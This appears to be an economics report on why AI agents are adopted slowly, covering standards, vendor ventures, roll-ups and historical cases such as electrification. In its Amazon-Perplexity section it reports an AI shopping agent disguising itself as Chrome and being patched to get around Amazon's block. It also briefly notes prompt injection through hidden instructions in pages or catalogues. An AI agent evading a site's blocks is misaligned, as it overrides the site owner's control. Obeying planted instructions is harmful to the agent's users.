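Competitors have come together on standards for agents' tools and messages in far less time than the talks on shipping container sizes took. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a fund within the Linux Foundation that also started with projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A joined the fund in August 2026.

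Online checkout has gone less smoothly. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, along with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard developed with Stripe. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Etsy sellers would come first and that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow "soon". According to TechRound, only about a dozen Shopify merchants were live when OpenAI scaled the feature back. Vaughn writes in Forkast that it was gone by March 4, 2026.

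Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, blamed the delay on the AI applications, which he said had yet to let more merchants in. Retailers also had concerns. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that Gap chose a rival protocol from Google because Gap's chief technology officer thought it gave merchants more control over the shopping experience. Walmart was disappointed with Instant Checkout and decided to put its own agent inside ChatGPT.

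The difference probably arises because nobody earns much from the format of a data request, while the company that runs the checkout knows the customer and can suggest what to buy next. Commercial interests also slowed the internet standards that Simcoe studied. The pump manufacturer's purchase should be easier than a retail one, because the manufacturer may already have an account with the seller and pay by invoice. The two firms' agents need proof of authority more than a new way to pay.

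### Amazon and Perplexity

A protocol lets an agent make a request, but the other firm can still refuse it. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. The dispute over that assistant is the clearest test so far of who decides whether an agent may use another firm's site.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's side of their dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing orders for its customers through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store, presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

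Amazon objected that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. It also objected that tracking the agent cost it money and that researchers had found attackers could hijack Comet with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Later, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued that it had to filter out agents' visits before charging advertisers. In its public statement, Amazon compares Perplexity to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

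Perplexity replied that shoppers should be free to choose their own assistant and that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing them advertisements and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Both companies' arguments bear on whether assistants should have to identify themselves. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. A rule that agents must identify themselves therefore also lets websites block them.

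Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon, reasoning that Amazon had not authorized its access even if Amazon's customers had. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool.

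The court also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban.

The ruling gives business agents only limited freedom. A manufacturer's purchasing agent is likely to run on a software vendor's servers and contact the supplier's system directly, and the court left open whether the vendor would then be liable. It also left open claims for breach of contract, so a website can still ban agents in its terms of use and sue over violations. A supplier can also still block any agent it can recognize. The FIDO Alliance's planned standards would help a business tell authorized agents from others, which could make blocking easier but would also give a cautious supplier more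 reason to let agents in.

Amazon may be a poor guide to what most suppliers will do, because it sells advertising and so has a reason to want people on its pages. A bearing supplier earns its money from bearings and should welcome a customer that orders at night without a salesman. It is more likely to worry about price, since an agent can compare 40 catalogues in a few minutes.

### Can agents do without standards?

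Comet shopped on Amazon without any protocol, by using the same pages as a human customer. If agents can read documents, write emails and use ordinary screens, firms may need far fewer standards than they once did. This argument is strong where excess inertia is the obstacle, because such an agent is useful to the first firm that buys it.

In the ten-firm example, a shared order format cost each firm $5,000 a year and was worth $1,000 to it for each partner that also switched. Suppose a firm could instead spend the $5,000 on an agent that handles its partners' emailed orders and saves $600 a year per partner, whether or not those partners switch. With nine partners, the firm would save $5,400 and come out $400 ahead. That is a tenth of the $4,000 it would gain if all ten firms used the shared format, but the firm doesn't have to wait for the others. The agent pays for itself if it delivers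 at least 56% of the format's benefit per partner.

Whether an agent can deliver that much depends partly on its error rate. If it completes each of the six steps of the bearing purchase correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 59 of every 1,000 orders would need correcting. If it completes each step correctly 95% of the time, about 265 would.

Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that interfaces built for people make delegating work to agents riskier by raising their error rates. The essay gives reasons for this but no measurements. A supplier can also redesign its order page without notice and break every agent that relied on the old one, while an MCP feature keeps working for at least a year after the project retires it.

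Better models should make fewer of these errors, so this reason for wanting standards will probably weaken. But even a better model will still need the supplier's consent. A supplier that wants to keep an agent out can require a code sent to an employee's phone at every login, and a more capable agent would still need the employee to hand over the code. Rothschild and colleagues also think the tighter limits on agents are institutional. They expect firms to keep agents in advisory roles until somebody can inspect what the agents did and obtain redress when something goes wrong.

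Many firms will use screens for some transactions and standards for others. An agent can use existing websites and email to make small, occasional purchases from suppliers that will never run an MCP server. If a manufacturer orders thousands of parts a week from one supplier, the errors add up, and it becomes worth agreeing on data fields and building a dedicated connection.

### Security reviews, liability and insurance

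Before two firms let their systems deal with each other directly, each may want to review the other's security. A manufacturer's agent will read a supplier's catalogue, for example, so an attacker who altered the catalogue could plant instructions in it. The firms also have to agree on who pays for mistakes. A firm incurs these coordination costs again for every partner, unlike the fixed cost of connecting an agent to its own records.

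Suppose the manufacturer places 3,000 orders a year and saves $20 on each order its agent handles. Reviewing a supplier and agreeing on terms takes ten hours at $150 an hour, or $1,500.

| Number of suppliers | Orders per supplier | Yearly saving per supplier | Time to recover $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | $12,000 | About 7 weeks |
| 100 | 30 | $600 | 2.5 years |

If the manufacturer has to repeat the review every year, connecting the hundred small suppliers costs more than it saves, even if the agent and protocol are free. Connecting them would be worthwhile only if reviews became much cheaper, or if a third party reviewed each supplier once on behalf of all its customers.

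Liability is harder to standardize than security. If a manufacturer's agent orders 10,000 bearings instead of 1,000, the loss could fall on the manufacturer, the agent's vendor, the model's developer or the supplier. A signed record of what the manufacturer approved would show in a dispute that the agent had exceeded its limit, but it would not determine who pays to return the extra 9,000 bearings.

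Vendors can use their contracts to pass such risks on to customers. In Amazon's letter, Kaba complains that Perplexity's terms let it collect users' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping the data safe. Large companies have lawyers who can negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard ones or not use the product.

Insurance could make this easier, because an insured firm does not need to settle every possible loss with every partner in advance. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of insurance in a simulated economy. A small language model made the decisions for 300 firms over 300 simulated days. The firms chose among four AI vendors and, in half the runs, could buy cover from four insurers or a backstop fund. To generate realistic losses, the researchers had an AI agent do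 office tasks such as cleaning up files and editing records, and recorded what went wrong.

By the end of the simulation, 84% of firms used AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they could not. On average, 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it. Both versions started from identical settings, but Yuan and colleagues ran the comparison only three times, and a language model may not weigh risk as a manager would.

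The model also holds constant two problems found in real insurance markets. Insured firms may supervise their agents less carefully, and the firms with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover. Insurers usually respond by charging more or covering less, so the gain in a real market could well be smaller than nine points.

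## Reorganization and other investment inside the firm

Even a large company that faces strong competition and needs nothing from its partners can take decades to get much out of a new technology, because it has to change its own work first. Economists call the time and money spent on these changes complementary investment. It goes into new processes, data, training and equipment, without which the technology yields little. Some of the deployment lag would therefore remain even in an industry with no fragmentation.

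### Factories and the electric motor

For most of the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove a typical American factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day even when few machines were working, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how manufacturers switched to electric power in three steps over about 40 years.

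Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The owners got more convenient power, but the factory worked as it had before.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each department had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Workers could stop one department while the others ran, and architects could put departments in separate wings. Factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal after the change, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so the coal savings cut total cost by less than 1%.

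The last step, called unit drive, put a motor on every machine. It took five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. But managers could place machines in the order of the work, and with no shafts overhead, cranes could carry material anywhere in the plant. The engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His reports came from firms that had chosen to convert, so other factories might have gained less.

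| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Share of motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity | Typical use of motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 37% | Turning the old shafts, with group drive in some new plants |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | Unit drive |

The column on purchased electricity uses Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures from *Power in manufacturing*. Purchased electricity matters because part of the delay came from outside the factory. Until about 1914, most manufacturers that used motors had to generate their own electricity, which small firms often could not afford. Electric utilities then grew quickly, and their prices fell. Some also offered manufacturers help with switching to electric power. From 1905, for example, Detroit Edison lent them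 motors and did the engineering and installation for free.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the slow pace of factory electrification before the 1920s to the cost of replacing plants that were built for steam and water power and still worked. A firm putting up a new building could design it around electric motors, but a firm with a sound old building had to write it off first. Machine tools had to change too. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

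The productivity gains from electricity came late, and most industries saw them at about the same time. American manufacturers' output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital they used for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, although these differed greatly in the size and number of their firms. If industry structure had decided when electricity paid off, the groups would probably have sped up at more varied dates.

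Electricity was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave firms a strong reason to reorganize, and favourable investment conditions let them build new plants. Ford's moving assembly line spread in the same years. Most of these changes were easier to make in a factory without line shafts, so electricity and reorganization probably each made the other more valuable.

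### Mainframes and co-invention

The replacement of mainframe computers, a century after the first factory motors, shows in more detail which firms moved late. A mainframe was a central computer that ran nearly all of an organization's large programs. By the late 1980s, engineers had shown that desktop computers could share this work with smaller machines, called servers, over a network. The new systems seemed likely to be cheaper and much easier to use, and the trade press expected firms to switch quickly.

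Each organization first had to work out how to rebuild its own systems and procedures. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, call this work co-invention, because a technology's users must also invent before it becomes valuable. They followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such users, through 1994.

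Bresnahan and Greenstein found that sites with complex applications were slower to start switching from mainframes to servers when their own staff had written more of their most important programs. At these sites, a share of home-made programs 25 percentage points higher went with a wait 10% to 15% longer for the first server. At simpler sites, the share made almost no difference. A popular theory had predicted that the sites with the most complicated systems would switch first, because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes and had the most to gain.

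The same sites did not take longer to remove their last mainframe once they had started. This is evidence against the suspicion that computer departments were protecting their jobs, since a department that could delay the start would presumably have delayed the finish too. Bresnahan and Greenstein cautiously favour the simpler explanation that staff had to learn how to rewrite programs nobody else used, and that the work went ahead once they had. However, only a small minority of sites had given up mainframes entirely by 1994, so the evidence about finishing comes from the sites that finished earliest.

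Many large companies are in a similar position with AI agents. An insurer that has spent 30 years adapting its own claims software has more to work out than a rival that uses a standard product. Large companies have scale, but they often also have in-house systems that no vendor has seen.

### AT&T and its telephone operators

AT&T shows how slowly a company can deploy technology even without industry fragmentation. For most of the twentieth century it was the largest firm in the United States and provided most of the country's telephone service. It had plenty of capital and made its own equipment. By the 1920s, more than half its workers were operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard.

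Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not put its first dial telephones into service until November 1919, and it did not replace its last local operators until June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, try to explain why the change from operators to automatic switching took nearly 90 years.

AT&T was slow to adopt automatic telephone switching partly because early switches were poor. It tested its own in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved money nor improved service. But as its network grew, the number of operators had to grow faster than the number of customers, because a service area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In 1917, AT&T began advising its local companies to adopt automatic switching in large cities, where its engineers expected to need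 70% to 80% fewer operators.

By then the company had built almost everything else around the operator. She helped callers who did not know a number, timed their calls and wrote the tickets from which AT&T billed them. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial with ten holes could not send a name. AT&T solved this by putting letters next to the digits, so that a caller could dial the exchange as a three-character prefix. It also had to do the following:

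- rewire its exchanges, and sometimes put up new buildings;
- issue new telephones, numbers and directories;
- teach customers to dial, through newspapers, radio, cinemas and live demonstrations;
- find new ways to handle emergencies, enquiries and billing;
- hire temporary operators for the months before each changeover, and technicians for afterwards;
- persuade regulators to accept new prices, as its costs shifted from wages to equipment.

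Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this "integral", meaning that it interacts with most of the others. They contrast it with tasks such as washing clothes, which a machine can take over without disturbing anything else. AI has uses of both kinds. Software that flags suspicious card payments fits into a bank's existing routine. A robot waiter has to take orders, clear tables and bring the bill in step with the kitchen, or the restaurant must find other ways to do those things. By this distinction, an agent that drafts reports should spread much faster than one that takes over a claims department, even if both work equally well.

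Reorganization explains the decades before 1919 better than the ones after. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the rest took another 38 years. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this delay to the small size of rural exchanges, where a few operators could handle the calls and automatic equipment saved little. Because AT&T owned its exchanges, it could convert them without negotiating with other firms, but it still had to convert each one, and common ownership did not make the small ones worth converting.

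AT&T's slow automation is weak evidence that industry structure did not matter, for two reasons. First, AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and weak competition may have let it take its time. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulators allowed AT&T to justify higher rates by investing in equipment, which should have encouraged it to automate. Second, smaller companies moved first. A handful of independent telephone companies bought Strowger's automatic switches, especially for rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard day and night, and by 1904 AT&T's engineers were visiting independent exchanges to study the switches. These companies had less to change because they had fewer customers and a smaller system built around operators.

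### Why productivity can fall first

While a company reorganizes, it pays for work that its accounts barely record. As a result, measured productivity first dips and later climbs above its old level, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve.

A simple version of the accounting is

Y = B + S − N

A firm's measured output in a year is what it would have sold without the new technology, minus the output it gives up because staff are redesigning processes, preparing data and learning, plus the extra output from redesign it has already done. In the early years the loss is large and the gain is small, so measured output falls. Later the loss shrinks and the gain grows.

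Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. Ten of them work full-time for two years to rebuild its order processing around AI agents. Part of the new process works in the second year and all of it in the third.

| Year | N | S | Output sold (Y) | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
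| 1 | $1.0 million | 0 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | $95,000 | $105,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $1.5 million | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Productivity seems to fall by 10% in the first year, although the staff work as hard as ever, because a tenth of them are making something useful that the firm does not sell. From the first year to the third, productivity seems to rise by 28%, but the true rise is 15%. The firm sells $30 million of output over the three years, the same as if it had changed nothing, and it gains from the fourth year on.

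Even the 15% slightly overstates the workers' contribution, because part of the gain comes from the new process, an asset that cost $2 million to create. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use a fuller measure that compares output with capital as well as labour. In the later years, statisticians leave this hidden capital out of the inputs and so count its contribution as productivity.

A dip in productivity is weak evidence that a boom will follow, because a failed project would produce the same first-year figures as one that later succeeds. The evidence is stronger if firms are known to be spending on redesign and earlier spenders have begun to gain. The history of electrification only partly supports the J-curve explanation. Devine's figures show that American manufacturers' output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about 50% in the 1920s. But statisticians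 had counted the buildings and machines, so hidden investment cannot fully explain the fall.

### The steps that AI does not speed up

Work usually passes through several steps, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as they were. Suppose a job takes 50 hours of drafting, 30 of checking and 20 of final approval and delivery. If AI does all the drafting instantly, the job still takes 50 hours. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

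1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the factor is 1.8. An infinitely fast drafter would raise it only to 2, so making drafting more than ten times faster adds little. If the AI's drafts need ten more hours of checking than a person's, the factor drops to 1.7.

Even the factor of 2 is possible only if the people who used to draft can now check. If checking requires a specialist who is already fully busy, the firm finishes no more jobs than before, and unchecked drafts pile up. The firm can still save money by employing fewer drafters, but to finish more jobs it has to train more checkers or decide that some work needs less checking.

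Automating later steps brings larger gains. Once drafting is automatic, automating the 30 hours of checking cuts the job from 50 hours to 20, so the same people can do two and a half times as much. Firms may therefore see modest gains from AI for some time and then large ones when they automate the last few steps.

Software is the best place to measure this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a public record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete that finishes a line of code as the developer types, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on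 their own until they finish a task.

| Stage of the work | Level after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the work people do later in the process limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how well one input can replace another. At that value, more code is a very poor substitute for human effort in reviewing and releasing it.

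A simplified version of their model makes the number easier to grasp. Let output be

Q = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is code, H is the human effort that follows, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If C and H both start at 1, so does Q. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with any weights there is a ceiling that better code-writing cannot lift.

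Several things could make the attenuation look larger than it is. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, although adopters had previously followed the same trend as the comparison group. Each release may now contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. Demirer and colleagues could not measure quality directly, and they left out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the total.

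App store data are no more encouraging. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps have almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to discover them. If people need time, the bottleneck has moved outside the firm, to customers' attention.

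### What firms have invested so far

Evidence that complementary investment matters predates today's AI agents. Feigenbaum and Gross cite 2021 research by Brynjolfsson and others on predictive analytics, software that forecasts things such as demand or equipment failures. Companies gained from it only in combination with complements such as earlier investment in computing, educated workers and a suitable production strategy.

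The evidence on generative AI is more about what firms are trying than what they have spent. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether it will resemble the light bulb or the dynamo, the generator that made factory electrification possible. Light bulbs raised productivity as they spread, but the effect then faded. The dynamo led its users to invent new factory layouts and kept productivity growing for longer.

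*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 follow-up by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, finds suggestive evidence that generative AI is a technology like the dynamo. It lists many inventions built on the models, such as agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims. It also finds that companies in information, healthcare, finance and electricity were experimenting with ways to cut costs, but often ran into regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs, and some projects had disappointed. Programming was one of the exceptions, and firms adopted AI quickly there.

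Hiring gives a rough idea of where firms are building AI skills. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills, up from 10% in 2021. The share across all sectors was 7%. A firm can mention AI in an advertisement without planning to reorganize, so these figures may overstate the investment. But they also miss firms that train their existing staff.

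Firms' own accounts, such as those in the New York Fed's survey, suggest that most have barely started to reorganize. If a lack of reorganization is holding back the gains, AI should have had little effect on earnings so far, and most executives do report little effect. But they would probably report the same if the technology had little to offer their firms. Comparing firms that have rebuilt a process with similar firms that have only bought subscriptions would help distinguish the two explanations, provided the first group was not better run to begin with.

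### Can agents do the reorganizing?

AI agents could shorten this process because they can do part of the work themselves, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factory floor. An agent can read a firm's procedures, write the software that connects its systems and draft the training material. Much of what slowed the mainframe sites was rewriting in-house programs, a kind of work that agents now do well.

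Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that this will remove most of the delay. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, ranks five challenges in using an agent, from easiest to hardest:

1. explaining the task to it;
2. making sure that it tries to do what it was told;
3. checking that it can still succeed when it deals with other people and agents, who have aims of their own;
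4. getting it the information and help it needs from them;
5. getting partners, customers and regulators to allow it to act.

Better models help mainly with the first two. The others depend on what Bryan calls architecture, the slow-changing features of a firm and its surroundings, such as communication habits, managers' skills and the law. A worker can try a chatbot without changing any of these, but a carmaker's purchasing agent needs to know how useful a new part would be, and the workers who know may have reasons to hide it. A company may also keep reviewing each new program like a large vendor purchase, even when agents can write a single-use program in an afternoon.

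Bryan argues by analogy with a farmer in 1885 who hears about electricity and the petrol engine and looks forward to a lit kitchen and a faster trip to market. The tractor and the electric water pump ended up mattering far more, but they needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power lines. The analogy is a good guide to what has to change but a weaker one to how long the changes will take, because AI may help to design the new tools it needs, whereas no machine in 1885 could help to design the plough.

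The closest measurements come from software. In work by Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt the harness around a small model. This was real redesign, but it took place inside one program, where the agent could try a change, score it and try again. A company merging two departments gets one attempt and may not know for a year whether it worked.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that line completion raised releases by 10% and that agents working alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%. Together these gains come to about 32%, roughly the same as the 30% they estimate for all generations of tools combined. Agents that work on their own therefore seem to have added little to releases so far, although they raised the number of commits.

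Reorganization follows the same arithmetic as any other job. Suppose that rebuilding a claims department takes 50 weeks to map procedures and write software, 30 weeks to run trials on real claims, and 20 weeks to agree on who will do what afterwards. Agents that did the first part instantly would halve the total time. They could also shorten the trials by running them on old claims. The last 20 weeks would shrink only if the people involved could agree sooner, and some of them stand to lose their jobs. In the iron ore mines, managers and unions did not reach such an agreement for decades, until the mines were close to shutting.

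Firms can get some of the gain without reorganizing by giving an agent one person's step and leaving the rest alone. This is quick because the surrounding work stays the same, as it did when factories replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept their layout. To go further in software, a company would have to let agents review code as well as write it. It could begin with minor changes, have a person and an agent review each one separately, and drop the human review for the kinds of change on which the two almost always agree. Changes where a mistake would be serious will be harder to hand over, because someone has to answer for the result and will probably want to read the code.

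## Vendors, mergers, new entrants and cheaper coordination

A small firm may not have to connect an AI agent or redesign its work alone. A vendor can do much of the work once for many firms, or an investor can buy the firms and do it for them. A new company built around AI can instead take their customers. Agents may also make it cheaper for separate firms to work together, in which case the number of firms in an industry would matter less.

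### Vendors and installers

When a thousand firms share one system, each pays little towards building it, and the cost of connecting to it determines which firms adopt it. Some vendors reduce that cost by having their agent work through a web browser, as an employee would. CPA Practice Advisor's *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* describes an agent that prepares tax returns using the web tools an accounting firm already has. Another agent compares the draft with the client's documents, and an accountant approves the result. The vendor, TaxGPT, projects that this will save 45 minutes on each individual return. At that rate, a 20-person firm that prepares 2,000 of them in a season would save 1,500 hours, or about three quarters of an employee's working year.

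That figure is a sales projection, but the product needs nothing from other firms. It also benefits from an existing standard, the tax form the government prescribes. Most business processes have no such standard. Two regional banks may approve loans with different software, rules and records, so someone has to adapt an agent to each bank.

AI developers have begun to sell that adaptation themselves. Consulting firms already install Anthropic's model, Claude, for the largest companies. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a separate business for mid-sized customers, such as community banks and regional health systems, which lack the staff to do the work. Its example is a network of physician practices, where engineers would work with clinicians to build tools for documentation and insurance approvals that fit the staff's existing routines.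 The founding investors were Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. In the joint press release published by GIC (2026), which also invested, Blackstone's president calls the shortage of skilled installers one of the most significant bottlenecks to companies' adoption of AI, though he has an interest in saying so because his firm now sells installation.

The business launched in July under the name Ode. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describes it as built on Fractional AI, an engineering firm the venture bought in May. By August it had about 160 people and planned to sell well beyond companies owned by private equity, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). Anthropic plans a similar consultancy with the investor Hg in London and Berlin, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*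 (2026).

OpenAI started its own version a week after Anthropic's announcement. The OpenAI Deployment Company has more than $4 billion in initial investment, and OpenAI (2026) says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A typical job begins with a study of where AI would create the most value. Managers and engineers then choose a few processes, and the engineers build, test and install agents connected to the customer's data and controls. At its launch, the company agreed to buy a consultancy with about 150 specialists in this work, and a second purchase in July raised the total to hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

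Even so, the venture was still choosing its first customers after the July purchase, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. OpenAI's existing installation teams place one to five engineers with a customer for a few months to several years. At the Spanish bank BBVA, one engineer helped raise the accuracy of a credit-risk tool from under 60% to 80% after the bank's own team had worked on it for months. The tool is still wrong a fifth of the time, so people need to check it. BBVA is also an investor in the venture.

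If the company had 300 engineers working in teams of three, and each team spent six months on a customer, it would finish 200 jobs a year and need ten years to reach the 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor. It could go faster if it reused what it built for one customer at the next, which OpenAI says it intends to do, or if agents did more of the engineering. But installers who charge for months of engineers' time will not reach a dental practice with eight staff. That practice has to wait until someone turns the repeated parts of these jobs into a product like the tax agent.

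The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that both developers' ventures are still working out prices and struggling to hire enough engineers. Payment by results would help cautious customers, because the installer would bear the loss if the agent failed. It would also limit the work to processes whose results both sides can measure.

### Buying the firms

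Some investors think it is quicker to buy small firms than to sell them software. Contrary Research's *The Vertical AI Playbook* gives long sales cycles as one reason. In what investors call an AI roll-up, a buyer acquires many firms in one trade, installs the same AI in all of them, and uses the higher profits to buy more. This removes two of the obstacles vendors face, because the owner can order every office to adopt the system and spread the cost of building it over all of them.

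In *The Future of Services* (2025), General Catalyst, a leading investor, says the companies it backs aim to double profit margins, often to 30% or 40%, and to raise growth from single digits to 10% to 20%. The table combines its account with PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI*, which updates the deals to August 2026. The companies or their backers reported all the results.

| Buyer | What it buys | Deals so far | Claimed result |
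|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Local accounting firms | 48 firms | Up to 98% accuracy in tax data entry |
| Dwelly | British rental agencies | 6 agencies by August 2025; over 15,000 properties a year later | One manager oversees over 300 homes, up from about 100 |
| Long Lake | Managers of homeowner associations and other services | 18 firms by August 2025; a $6.3 billion deal for a business travel company in May 2026 | Staff 25% to 30% more productive in association management |
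| Crescendo | Call centres | PartnerHero, with 200 customers | Gross margins of 60% to 65% or more |

Money is not holding these buyers back. Current's owner, Thrive Holdings, raised $2 billion in August 2026 (Dina 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). Another buyer, Beacon, acquires about one small software company a week (Dina 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). In accounting, ownership was already changing quickly without AI. CPA Trendlines' *The 7.6x Machine* counts 875 firms worldwide bought by private equity-backed businesses, and another 177 in which private equity invested directly. Most of these deals had nothing to do with AI, so they indicate how fast investors can buy firms but offer little evidence of how fast investors can change the work inside them.

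The most specific result comes from tax preparation. In December 2025, OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place engineers and researchers inside Thrive's accounting and IT firms (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes six months of joint work on an agent for Crete, a Thrive-backed group of more than 30 accounting firms. OpenAI reports that an early version processed 7,000 returns with 97% accuracy and cut preparation time by a third. If a 20-person firm handles 2,000 returns a season, three or four such firms would handle that many, so the pilot probably touched a small part of the work of a group with revenue above $300 million.

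Cutting preparation time by a third could raise a firm's margins a lot or not at all, depending on how it charges. For example, an accounting firm might bill $10 million a year and spend $8.5 million, with preparation making up half of each. This example assumes the firm cuts its staff costs in line with the hours saved.

| | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | $10.00 million | $8.50 million | $1.50 million | 15% |
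| After, with fixed fees | $10.00 million | $7.08 million | $2.92 million | 29% |
| After, with hourly billing | $8.33 million | $7.08 million | $1.25 million | 15% |

If the firm charges fixed fees, its margin nearly doubles but stays below 40%. If it bills by the hour, it earns less than before unless it finds new clients to fill the hours. CPA Trendlines' *Private Equity’s Big Bet Faces an AI Shake-Up* raises the same worry about roll-ups in law and accounting. Crescendo avoids the problem by charging for each customer request it resolves.

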